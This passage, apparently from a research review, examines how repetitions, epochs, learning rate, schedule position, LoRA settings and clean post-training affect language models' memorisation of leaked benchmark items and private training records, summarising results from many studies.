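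What the question gives away also matters. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, added invented customer records to a fine-tuning set and trained models to output a four-digit code for each customer. They then hid the code and ranked the correct one against all 10,000 possibilities. Their score is

log₂(10,000 / rank)

It is about 1 for a typical random guess and 13.3 if the correct code ranks first. (Privacy researchers call this score "exposure", but it is unrelated to the number of exposures k.)

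When the training prompt did not contain the code, the median score for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reached the maximum by 16 appearances. When the prompt did contain the code, the median was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code from the prompt instead of memorising it. Prompts that contained the code in a disguised form, such as binary, generally led to intermediate scores.

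If the same applies to benchmarks, a model should memorise a reading question with its answer in the passage less strongly than a trivia question, even after many repetitions. It may also memorise less when it can work out an answer easily. Neither prediction has been tested directly on benchmark items, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether harder benchmarks such as AIME need a larger dose for the same gain.

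### Heavy repetition can harm other items

The models in *Contamination Budget* became worse at anagrams and addition problems outside the training set as repetitions increased. On a separate set of anagrams, accuracy fell below that of the original models. The effect was much smaller on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA and did not seem to depend on difficulty. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed, apart from a slight drop above 40 copies.

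The gap between seen and held-out items can therefore overstate the inflation of a benchmark score, the reverse of what happened with MuSR. Suppose c is 1%, and accuracy rises by 30 points on the seen items and falls by 10 points on the rest. The gap grows by 40 points, but the overall score falls by 9.6 points.

Some of this harm probably comes from training on so few different examples, and might not occur with an ordinary fine-tuning set. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that a model trained for 128 epochs on 400 long worked solutions lost no more of its earlier abilities than one trained for a single epoch on 51,200 solutions.

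### Following the same items through every dose

A study of private data avoids the problem of changing items. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B separately for each number of copies, using the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers each time. They then gave the model the text before each item and checked whether it produced the address or phone number. It recovered none with one copy, 36% with five, 90% with ten, 95% with 20 and 98% with 50. In 98% of cases, if the model could recover an item at one number of copies, it could also recover it whenever there were more copies. This supports the idea of a threshold r* for each item, at least for this kind of data.

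The number of copies needed for memorisation differed widely between models. In the main experiment, the private data made up about 10% of the training set, each item appeared between 1 and 50 times, and each model was trained with LoRA for three epochs. Gemma-2-2B recovered 47% of items with five copies and 88% of those with ten. Llama-3.2-1B recovered 16% and 64% at the same numbers of copies. Gemma-3-1B recovered almost none of the items with up to ten copies, 8% of those with 20 and 62% of those with 50. VaultGemma-1B, which Google pretrained with a method that limits the influence of any single text, recovered only 46% of items with 50 copies.

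These figures count copies in the training set, so ten copies mean up to 30 exposures. They show that three models with about a billion parameters each can need very different numbers of copies under the same training recipe. They are not estimates for benchmark items, because the learning rate was a fortieth of the one in *Contamination Budget*, and an email address takes several tokens to reproduce while a multiple-choice answer may take one.

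The number of repetitions needed can also depend on how often other items in the training set are repeated. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how well GPT-OSS-20B memorised codes that appeared four times. The median score was 3.4 when all the customer records appeared four times, but reached the maximum of 13.3 when the training set also contained records that appeared more often. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also processes images, they kept the less frequent items and their positions the same and added others that appeared 8 or 16 times. The median score for items that appeared once rose from 4.1 to 7.0. Perhaps the heavily repeated items teach the model the general task of recalling a code, so it has less to learn about each of the others.

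This is a problem for the single-run design, in which different items get different numbers of copies. If heavily repeated items make the others easier to memorise, the design underestimates how many copies an item would need in a training set without them. In Noor and colleagues' study, the bias seems small for Gemma-2-2B, because the main experiment and the one with the same 50 items gave similar results.

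### Ten copies or ten epochs?

Ten copies in one epoch and one copy in ten epochs both give k = 10, but the training runs differ. Suppose a developer has 9,000 clean examples and 100 test items. With ten copies of each test item and one epoch, the run covers 10,000 examples, test items make up 10% of them, and two copies of the same item are about 900 examples apart. With one copy and ten epochs, the run covers 91,000 examples, test items make up 1.1% of them, and the average gap is 9,100 examples. The model also sees every clean example ten times instead of once.

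The developer could remove most of these differences by using 90,000 different clean examples in the single-epoch run. The two runs would then have about the same length, share of test items and average gap between exposures, but they could still differ in how the exposures are spaced, the learning rate at each exposure and the repetition of clean data.

Each epoch includes every copy exactly once, but shuffling may place copies close together or even in the same batch. Copies in the same batch contribute to a single training step, so an item with 100 copies in *Contamination Budget* would have affected only about 52 of the run's 63 steps.

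The gap between exposures to an item may matter less in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Kopiczko and colleagues found that after 16 epochs, models predicted nearly all the tokens in their training examples correctly, whether there were 200 examples or 3,200, even though the gap was 16 times as long in the larger set. Models may forget too slowly for such gaps to matter. In a pretraining experiment reported in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that a 100-million-parameter model's lower loss on text it had already seen mostly faded over the next 1 to 5 billion tokens. A fine-tuning epoch of a few million tokens is hundreds of times shorter, so the model would normally see an item again long before forgetting it.

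However, in Pletenev and colleagues' largest experiment, recall of new facts was much lower when known facts made each epoch longer. Token accuracy, which was already about 76% after one epoch, may be less sensitive to the gap because many tokens in a worked solution are predictable anyway.

**Learning-rate schedule.** Epochs spread a test item's exposures evenly over the schedule, whereas shuffled copies fall at random. With eight copies, there is a 17% chance that none falls in the last fifth of training. To test how much position matters, Schwarzschild and colleagues placed all eight appearances of a record in the first, middle or last fifth of training. The table gives the median score for GPT-OSS-20B.

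| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.7 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Declining (cosine schedule) | 8.8 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

With a constant learning rate, later appearances had a stronger effect because less training followed them. With a declining rate, the last appearances had almost no effect because the training steps had become so small. The final epoch under a declining rate should therefore add less memorisation than earlier epochs. The two rows are not comparable because Schwarzschild and colleagues chose each training recipe for its performance on the task.

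They also varied the number of steps between an item's two appearances in experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the learning rate declined during training, the model remembered an item better if the appearances were 125 steps apart than if they were 16 steps apart. The wider gap also put the first appearance at a higher learning rate, so the spacing may not be the cause, and the result is not clear evidence that spreading repetitions across epochs improves memorisation.

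Training for more epochs repeats the clean examples as well as the test items. In the forgetting experiments described earlier, Bordt and colleagues found that a model forgot less when it trained repeatedly on the same text than when it kept receiving new text. On that evidence, ten epochs should leave a somewhat stronger memory of a test item than ten copies of it mixed into clean examples that the model sees only once.

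Repeating clean data can also raise benchmark scores. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on ordinary worked solutions for 51,200 steps in every run. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was 17% after one epoch on 51,200 examples and 39% after 16 epochs on 3,200. Much of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers, which they did in 24% of attempts after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs. A score that rises with every epoch is therefore not enough to show contamination, and a clean comparison model needs to be trained for the same number of epochs.

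None of these experiments compares duplicating test items in the training data to training on the same items for more epochs, with everything else equal, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Memorisation from epoch to epoch

In 2021, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 models per data set for 60 epochs each. Counterfactual memorisation kept growing after validation accuracy began to fall at around epoch 5. For about 59% of the news articles, it increased at every stage they measured, and they found no article for which it clearly decreased. Most of the effects were small, since 85% of the articles never scored above 0.2, a gain of 20 percentage points in token accuracy.

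This measure rises with more epochs but falls when the data contains near-duplicates of the item. A low score for a duplicated item therefore does not show that the model failed to memorise it.

Those models had about 112 million parameters and started from scratch. Later work found the same growth in the fine-tuning of much larger models, and over fewer epochs. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments with a fixed number of steps, Olmo3-7B's token accuracy on its training examples rose as follows:

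| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | 75.7% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 92.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

Because every run had the same number of steps, longer training can't explain the increase. The increase was faster in the smaller Qwen3-4B, which reached 96.1% after eight epochs and 99.9% after 16. Spiesberger and colleagues' results at epochs 5 and 10, described earlier, show a similar rise for real benchmark items, though its speed varied by model.

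In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) used a stricter test. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs and counted a training example as memorised if the model could continue it word for word for 20 tokens. The number of memorised examples rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before the models reached their best validation scores. A developer who stops training when the validation score peaks may therefore still have a model that has memorised part of its training data.

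### An audit of image-captioning metrics

The clearest epoch-by-epoch evidence on leaked test items comes from a different kind of model, one trained to rate image captions as people would. Researchers use these models as metrics to compare captioning systems. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the data behind several of these metrics and found that 68% of the samples in one test set, Polaris, were also in the training data of a metric called Pearl, almost always with the same human ratings.

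They retrained Pearl with and without the duplicated samples and tested it after every epoch. They measured how closely the metric's ranking of captions agreed with the human ranking, on a scale where 100 points would be close to perfect agreement. On the duplicated samples, the models trained with them scored 2.5 points higher than the models trained without them after the first epoch, and 10.4 points higher at the end of training. On the rest of the test set, all the models stayed within half a point of each other throughout training.

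This pattern is hard to explain without memorisation. If the duplicates were just useful training data, the metric should also have improved on other samples. In a further control, Zhang, Li and colleagues removed the same amount of similar data but kept the duplicates, and the full gain on the duplicated samples remained. Some runs stopped earlier than others, so the averages for later epochs include fewer runs, and the final figure of 10.4 is less certain than the trend.

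Another metric, DENEB, gained far less from its duplicates, only 0.1 points after the first epoch and never more than 0.9. It was trained on each duplicated caption once per epoch, whereas Pearl was trained on each of its duplicates 6.4 times on average, because its data repeated a caption for every human rating. To rule out differences between the metrics themselves, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the same small neural network on each data set. It gained 8.4 points from the duplicates in Pearl's data and 3.2 from those in DENEB's. A simple linear model gained about 2 points from either, so the extra copies seem to matter only if the model has enough capacity to memorise them.

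### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually save a checkpoint after each epoch and keep the one with the best validation score. Pearl's validation score varied by at most 0.5 points between the epochs of a run, while its gain on duplicated samples grew by about 2 points per epoch. Small random differences in validation score could therefore determine which epoch was kept and how inflated the reported result was. Zhang, Li and colleagues call the choice "close to arbitrary". They recommend training a metric at least three times, averaging the results and stating how the checkpoint was chosen.

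The rule for choosing a checkpoint can also consistently raise or lower memorisation. In Slack and Al Moubayed's experiments, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation perplexity left more memorised text than choosing the one with the best task accuracy. They also tried stopping training as soon as the model's output overlapped too much with short phrases from its training data. This reduced the proportion of memorised examples in Llama 3 70B from 25.7% to 11.6%, but lowered task performance by about 8 points.

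## How does the learning rate change memorisation?

A higher learning rate usually makes a model memorise its training examples in fewer epochs. Most of the evidence comes from training problems, private records and pretraining text, because experiments with leaked test items have rarely varied the learning rate.

### What one training step does to an item

The simplest case is plain gradient descent with one item per step. Let L be the model's loss on a test item and g the gradient of that loss. A step on the item changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, and if the step is small,

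L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of the gradient. Doubling the learning rate doubles the fall in loss.

When the model next trains on another example, with gradient h, the item's loss changes by about −η g·h. If the two examples pull the parameters in similar directions, g·h is positive and the item's loss falls a little further. If they conflict, g·h is negative and the step undoes some of what the model has learned about the item. This change is also proportional to η, so a higher learning rate makes the model memorise an item faster but also forget it faster when later examples conflict with it.

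Suppose ‖g‖² is 4 and g·h is −0.2 at every later step. At a learning rate of 0.01, the step on the item lowers its loss by 0.04 and each later step raises it by 0.002. At 0.02, the figures are 0.08 and 0.004. Twenty later steps cancel the gain in both cases, but after five steps the remaining gain is 0.06 at the higher rate and 0.03 at the lower rate. If little training follows the last exposure, as in a short fine-tuning run, the higher rate should leave a larger reduction in the item's loss.

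For larger steps, curvature matters too. The change in the item's loss from a step on other data is then about

−η g·h + ½η² hᵀHh

where H describes how the item's gradient changes as the parameters move. Once the model has memorised the item, g is close to zero and the first term almost disappears. The second term is usually positive, because nearly any move away from a minimum raises the loss, and doubling η makes it four times as large. Raising the rate can therefore speed up the loss of well-memorised items more than it speeds up learning.

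### Adam and batch size

Adam, the update rule on which AdamW is based, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Each parameter then moves by up to roughly η per step, whether the gradients are large or small. On the first step, the item's loss falls by about η times the sum of the absolute values in g, instead of η times the sum of their squares as in plain gradient descent. The effect is still proportional to η, but learning slows less when the gradients shrink, such as when the model has nearly fitted a small training set. Learning rates for Adam and plain gradient descent are therefore not comparable.

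Training averages the gradients in a batch of B examples, so with plain gradient descent each item's own effect is divided by B. Adam partly reverses this reduction, because averaging makes the whole gradient smaller and Adam scales it back up. If the examples' gradients point in mostly unrelated directions, an item's effect with Adam falls only by a factor of √B. At the same learning rate, an item would then have about 2.8 times as much influence per exposure in batches of 16 as in batches of 128.

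### Mathematics problems at five learning rates

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of problems and worked solutions derived from GSM8K and MATH. They used LoRA with batches of 128 for ten epochs, at learning rates of 2×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁵, 5×10⁻⁵, 2×10⁻⁴ and 5×10⁻⁴.

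Perplexity on the training problems fell throughout, and the model memorised them faster at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴ than at 5×10⁻⁵. At 2×10⁻⁶, it still answered fewer than 70% of them correctly after ten epochs.

On the GSM8K test set, which was not in the training data, perplexity stayed fairly low at the two smallest learning rates. At 2×10⁻⁴ and 5×10⁻⁴ it fell at first and then rose, while accuracy remained stable. Ruan and colleagues call this combination of rising perplexity and stable accuracy over-memorisation, and they trace it to the loss function. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for a token j is p_j − 1 if j is the next token in the training solution and p_j otherwise, where p_j is the probability the model gives to j. Each repetition therefore raises the score of one token and lowers the scores of all the others, including tokens that would begin an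 equally valid solution. The model can still reach the right answer through the solution it gives the most probability, but it gives less and less probability to solutions written by other people.

A lower learning rate delayed the rise in test perplexity but did not prevent it. After 20 epochs at 2×10⁻⁵, perplexity had risen to 16, similar to the level at 2×10⁻⁴, and accuracy was still above 70%.

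Ruan and colleagues compared two checkpoints from the run at 2×10⁻⁴ to find out what harm over-memorisation does. The checkpoints differ in the number of epochs, so the comparison does not directly measure the harm done by a higher learning rate.

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K with a short neutral opening added (average of four) | 74.1% | 72.4% |
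| Average accuracy on six other benchmarks | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Chance that a training problem has a lower loss than an unseen one | 58.5% | 72.2% |

The added openings were phrases such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together", which should make no difference to a model that can solve the problem. The loss of transfer is less certain than it appears from the average, because about half of it comes from the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Both checkpoints scored below the 25% expected from guessing on that part, so the answer format may be the cause.

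The models in these experiments memorised training problems, not test items. The stable GSM8K accuracy is therefore not inflated, and the results do not show how much leaked test items would raise it. The results do suggest that the learning rate affects how many epochs a model needs to memorise a leaked problem with its solution.

They also show a weakness of loss as a measure of contamination. Between epochs 3 and 10, test perplexity rose by a factor of about 4.5, an increase of 1.5 in the loss per token. The gap in loss between seen and held-out items could grow by that much even if the model's memory of the seen items did not improve.

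### Is a higher rate just more training?

A model moves further per epoch at a higher rate, so it might memorise more only because it has fitted its training data more closely. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tested this by comparing models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned small models from the Pythia family on two kinds of private record:

- The first data set consists of student essays that contain names, email addresses and other personal details. The model trains on every token.
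- In the second, MedCase, each clinical case has an invented patient identifier. The model trains to give the diagnosis from the case and the identifier. The test then leaves out the case, so the model has to remember which diagnosis belongs to which identifier.

One of their scores is simply the probability per token that the model gives to the secret. Another, the target reference advantage (TRA), compares the model with a second one trained in the same way on the other half of the records:

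TRA(x) = average of [ln p_target(x_t) − ln p_reference(x_t)]

The average is over the secret's tokens. In expectation, TRA equals counterfactual memorisation measured in log-probability, but it needs two models instead of hundreds. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report how well each score separates secrets in the training data from unseen ones, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation).

The researchers first stopped every run at its lowest validation loss. Memorisation rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series of runs, some of which used a third data set of invented job applications. The number of epochs can't explain this. On the essays, the 70-million-parameter model memorised least at the smallest learning rate, although it trained for nine to ten epochs at that rate and only three to five at higher rates.

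Comparing runs at equal training loss is a stricter test. On MedCase, leakage as measured by the probability score was lower with a smaller learning rate at every level of fit. The scores for the smallest and largest rates still differed by 0.3 to 0.4 when all the runs had reached a training loss near zero. Under TRA, the difference was only about 0.1 for the 160-million-parameter model and half that for the smaller model.

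The pattern on the essays was weaker. At the smallest learning rate, training loss fell only to about 1.5 in sixty epochs, so the comparison covers only the early part of training. Over that range, the smallest rate gave the least memorisation on every score. The largest rate scored about 0.1 higher than the middle one on the probability score and TRA, but the two were level on a third score, which adjusts for how predictable each token is.

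The choice of score also matters when each run stops at its best validation loss. On MedCase, the probability score rose from about 0.3 at the smallest learning rate to 0.8 at the largest, while TRA stayed near 0.65. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues explain that TRA's reference model trains at the same rate, so any confidence the rate adds to every token cancels out. The amount memorised may still have changed, because the scale measures how reliably the score separates the two groups, not how far apart their scores are.

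It is unclear why a higher learning rate leads to more memorisation at the same fit. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that a larger step stores more of an example's details before other updates erase them, but they did not test this directly.

The MedCase result applies only partly to benchmarks. A model can reach zero training loss by linking the diagnosis to the identifier, to the text of the case, or to both, but the MedCase test detects only the link to the identifier. In a benchmark test, the model normally sees the full question. If two contaminated models have the same very low loss on the same leaked answers, they will answer those items about equally well, whatever their learning rates. The learning rate could still affect how well they answer reworded or held-out items.

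*TRAP* also tests the effect of batch size. The model made a single pass through the data, taking at least one full step on each example separately. On MedCase, it memorised as much as it did in seventy epochs with batches of 16 at the same learning rate, although its validation loss was worse. On the essays, it memorised less than with the ordinary recipe. An essay contains only a few sensitive tokens, so even a step devoted to one essay may barely change the model's predictions of them.

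### Can more epochs make up for a lower rate?

If an item's gradient g stayed the same, k exposures at learning rate η would lower its loss by about kη‖g‖². At a tenth of the learning rate, the same reduction would take ten times as many epochs. However, the gradient changes as the model learns, and the published results do not fit this inverse relationship.

In Ruan and colleagues' runs, the learning rate declined linearly, so its average was about half the peak. Summed over training, the learning rate for twenty epochs at a peak of 2×10⁻⁵ is therefore about the same as for one epoch at a constant 2×10⁻⁴. The run with a peak of 2×10⁻⁴ had reached about two and a half times that total by epoch 3, but its test perplexity was only around 3.5, compared with 16 at the end of the 2×10⁻⁵ run. Repetition seems to have contributed more to over-memorisation than the total size of the steps.

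This calculation is rough. Ruan and colleagues give 10,000 problems as the training set in one description of the slower run's results and 100,000 in another, and a smaller set would be easier to memorise. Memorisation also affects test perplexity only as a side effect, so perplexity doesn't measure how well the model remembers any particular problem.

Extra epochs did not make up for a low learning rate in one of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments. They trained on 20 medical cases mixed into 2,000 job applications, so about 1% of the examples were medical. The ordinary run stopped after 24 epochs and gave the secret diagnoses about 4,400 times the probability that the reference model gave them. A run at a lower learning rate lasted 129 epochs and stayed at chance. Training on the many job applications in between may have erased each small update before the model saw the medical cases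 again. They did only one run of each kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the product of learning rate and epochs does not reliably predict memorisation.

The learning rate and the share of test items also tend to change together in practice. Ruan and colleagues found that the best rate was 2×10⁻⁴ for 5,000 problems and 2×10⁻⁵ for 100,000, which they attribute to the larger set having more steps per epoch. A developer who tunes the rate for a small data set may therefore choose a high one, and the same number of leaked items makes up a larger share of a small set.

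### Position in the schedule

When the learning rate declines during training, an early exposure changes the parameters more but has longer to fade. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured both effects in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, during a first pass through 207 billion tokens of text from the Pile. Their estimate for text from step g, measured at a later checkpoint c, is

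τ(g, c) = [Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

Y is the average log-probability of a group of texts, and ∞ marks texts the model never trained on. Subtracting the second bracket removes the improvement the model would have made anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, needs only one training run with saved checkpoints.

Memorisation immediately after exposure was strongest early in training and weakened as the learning rate fell. But by the end of the first pass, the model had forgotten much of the early text and remembered the most recent text best. Lesci and colleagues hypothesise that large steps early in training overwrite older information, while small steps later preserve it. This fits the gradient calculation. The model also improves as the rate falls, so the weaker immediate memorisation could be partly due to smaller gradients.

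Batches seen at a very low learning rate are an exception to the recency effect. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured the loss of fully trained models on each of their training batches, in training order. In one run, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, and the final model had its lowest loss on batches from before the drop rather than on the most recent ones. When the rate fell linearly to zero, loss was also higher on the last batches than on those just before them.

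In the weighted sum given earlier, the update from step t contributes in proportion to η_t w_{t,T}, so a batch has little direct effect if its learning rate was tiny or if weight decay has since removed most of its update. Bergsma and colleagues found that they also had to reduce the predicted influence of early batches, because the gradients from those batches become less relevant as the model changes. They use the result to explain why Llama 3 405B did not improve on GSM8K validation problems after training on the GSM8K training set at the end of pretraining. Another possible explanation is that a model that already solves most such problems has little room to improve.

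This account fits Schwarzschild and colleagues' finding that, under a declining schedule, records seen in the last fifth of fine-tuning were hardly memorised. With a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate averages only 3% of its peak over that period. Lesci and colleagues' first pass, by contrast, ended two thirds of the way through the full schedule, when the learning rate was still about a quarter to a third of its peak.

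Many fine-tuning runs use little or no weight decay, so how much an update contributes to the final model depends mainly on the learning rate at that step. In a one-epoch run with a linear decline to zero, an item in the first tenth of training receives about 19 times the learning rate of an item in the last tenth. Shuffling therefore exposes the model to leaked items at very different learning rates, even if each item appears only once.

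### LoRA and full fine-tuning need different rates

In Wang and Li (2025), *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, LoRA appears to prevent memorisation almost completely. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten epochs, generated 1,000 texts from each model and searched them for plagiarism of the training data. When each paper appeared 20 times, over half the texts from the fully fine-tuned model paraphrased training text. With LoRA, the plagiarism rate was close to zero at every number of copies and every model size.

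However, Wang and Li used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found, across 14 Llama and Qwen models, that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. At equal rates, LoRA is therefore likely to learn less from each exposure, whether it is learning a skill or memorising a particular text. Wang and Li also applied LoRA only to the attention layers, and Thinking Machines found that this learns more slowly than applying it to the other layers.

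Part of the difference arises because LoRA's added matrix B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first. As B grows, the same learning rate produces larger changes in the model's output. In runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the best ratio of LoRA's learning rate to that of full fine-tuning seems to be nearer 15 than 10, although Thinking Machines call this evidence anecdotal. They have no adequate theory to explain the ratio of 10.

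The ratio also depends on LoRA's scaling factor, α. Most implementations multiply BA by α/r, where r is the width of the two matrices (not the number of copies, as elsewhere). At the start of training, doubling α changes the weights about as much as doubling the learning rate. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) confirms the tenfold ratio at α = 16, but finds that the best learning rate falls as α rises. With α at 256 or more, LoRA worked well at the usual rates for full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that the initialisation determines whether the best rate depends on the width. A LoRA learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing α, the width and the initialisation.

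Studies in this field often make the mistake of using one learning rate for every method. *Learning Rate Matters* retested nine variants of LoRA with extensive searches over learning rates and other settings, because many of the advantages reported for these variants came from fixed or narrowly tuned settings.

A fairer comparison would first tune each method and then compare memorisation at equal performance on new data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues plotted memorisation against performance for LoRA at several widths, but they used the learning rate from the full fine-tuning recipe. On the essays, LoRA reduced leakage with an acceptable loss of performance. On MedCase, it brought leakage close to that of a model that had not been fine-tuned, but only after losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

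Ruan and colleagues found that test perplexity began to rise around epoch 3 in full fine-tuning, earlier than with LoRA. They suggest that training more parameters increases over-memorisation, and perplexity did rise when they adapted more layers with LoRA. But in another comparison, LoRA at 2×10⁻⁵ and full fine-tuning at 2×10⁻⁶ both showed rising perplexity with stable accuracy, as we would expect from the tenfold rule.

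There is little reason to think that LoRA protects a benchmark from contamination. Wang and Li tested what models produced without a specific prompt, whereas a model tested on a benchmark is given the exact question. When Pletenev and colleagues asked a LoRA model directly about 3,000 new facts, it recalled 98% of them.

### Learning rates in experiments on test items

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closest to varying the learning rate on benchmark data. It proposes a contamination test based on how a model's confidence changes when the prompt includes other examples from the same data set. The paper fine-tunes models on benchmarks such as MMLU and tracks their confidence at several learning rates. When a model had already trained on a data set, even small updates caused an early drop in confidence. This shows that the change in confidence depends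 on the learning rate, but it does not show how accuracy changes, and the paper does not measure how the gap between seen and held-out items grows with the rate.

Other studies of leaked test items use different learning rates but don't test their effect. Sun and colleagues used 1×10⁻⁵ and 3×10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. By the tenfold rule, these are similar to 1×10⁻⁴ and 3×10⁻⁴ with LoRA, both below the 4×10⁻⁴ in *Contamination Budget*. Noor and colleagues' experiments on private data used LoRA at only 1×10⁻⁵, which may be one reason some of their models needed dozens of copies. These conversions are approximate because the studies also differ in batch size, schedule and LoRA settings.

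Differences in learning rate can change which of two models memorises more. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments on the essays, a model with a billion parameters memorised more than one with 70 million when both trained at the same rate, but less when the larger model trained at 1×10⁻⁵ and the smaller one at 1×10⁻⁴.

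## Does post-training on clean data hide the effect or bring it back?

Post-training on clean data can either hide the effect or bring it back. A model may store information about a test item without using it to answer, and later training can change whether it uses that information. The size of the measured effect therefore depends on when researchers test the model.

### Memorisation and exploitation

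Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, were the first to measure these two things separately. They pretrained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia text mixed with copies of a classification data set. In most runs this was SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. The copies contained labelled training examples and half of the test examples. They then fine-tuned the model on the training examples alone and calculated

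mem = A_pre(seen) − A_pre(held-out)

expl = A_ft(seen) − A_ft(held-out)

A_pre is the pretrained model's accuracy at filling in the hidden label that follows a review, and A_ft is its accuracy at the ordinary classification task after fine-tuning. The difference in A_pre measures memorisation, and the difference in A_ft measures exploitation.

With 200 copies in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia text, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points, but exploitation was below 1. Each group had 1,000 items, which gives a sampling error alone of about 4 points, so a small amount of exploitation could have gone unnoticed.

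To test the effect of timing, Magar and Schwartz put all the contaminated data in the first, middle or last third of pretraining. Exploitation was highest after early contamination, at up to 17 points. There was none after late contamination, even though the model could still fill in many of the labels. Memorisation was highest when the contaminated data was in the middle third. After early contamination, memorisation was lower than exploitation, so the fill-in test must have missed some of what the model had stored. Wei and colleagues also describe their tests as giving a lower bound on memorisation.

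The learning rate fell during these runs and was, on average, about four times higher in the first third than in the last. Magar and Schwartz therefore repeated the experiment at a constant rate, roughly three times the earlier average for the last third. Both measures rose for late contamination, so the low rate explains at least part of the weak effect. They conclude that the learning rate and the timing of contamination might both matter.

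Early contamination had the opposite result in the *Hubble* models, but those models had much more training afterwards in which to forget the test items. They were also tested without fine-tuning, so the result is closer to mem than to expl.

Magar and Schwartz also compared extra copies with extra epochs, which the fine-tuning experiments described earlier did not do. In continued pretraining, exploitation was 6.9 points with ten copies over five epochs, 7.7 with 50 copies in one epoch, and 2.1 with ten copies in one epoch. The number of exposures seems to matter much more than whether they come from copies or epochs, although the five-epoch run also repeated the Wikipedia text.

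All of these models were about the size of BERT, with a few hundred million parameters at most, and they were weak at the task. In the main setting, held-out accuracy on SST-5 was 34%, against 45% for standard BERT, so remembered labels could raise accuracy more. The percentages are a poor guide to modern models, but the distinction still applies.

### A gap that closes and reopens

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied larger models and tasks with written answers. They continued pretraining four open models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. One version of each model also trained on five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets, scattered through the first 2 billion tokens, so the leaked fraction c was 100% and k was 5. About 23 billion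 clean tokens followed. If a GSM8K item with its solution is 200 tokens long, the five GSM8K copies made up about 0.005% of the data.

The contaminated Qwen2.5-1.5B scored well above the clean version soon after exposure, but the gaps were close to zero by the end of pretraining. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the benchmarks' own training sets, which contain no test items. They used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions in one experiment and GRPO in another. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

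Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both brought the gap back. The contaminated version led by more than 2 points, and by up to 4, in every case except Qwen2.5-0.5B after supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K. For the other three models, supervised fine-tuning produced a larger gap than reinforcement learning. On MBPP, Kocyigit and Yildirim report only the larger models because the smaller ones gave noisy scores.

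Schaeffer and colleagues' heavily contaminated models got worse after clean fine-tuning, but before that fine-tuning they still had a visible advantage from contamination. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning can both damage memorised solutions and make weaker traces of memorisation easier to use.

### Is the reopened gap an inflated score?

The contaminated models might also have become better at mathematics and programming. Kocyigit and Yildirim checked this with GSMPlus, a set of edited GSM8K problems, and with HumanEval for code. For mathematics they calculated

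d = (A_cont − A_clean on GSM8K) − (A_cont − A_clean on GSMPlus)

where A_cont and A_clean are the accuracies of the contaminated and clean versions. A general improvement should appear on both benchmarks and leave d near zero. If the model only remembers leaked answers, d should be positive.

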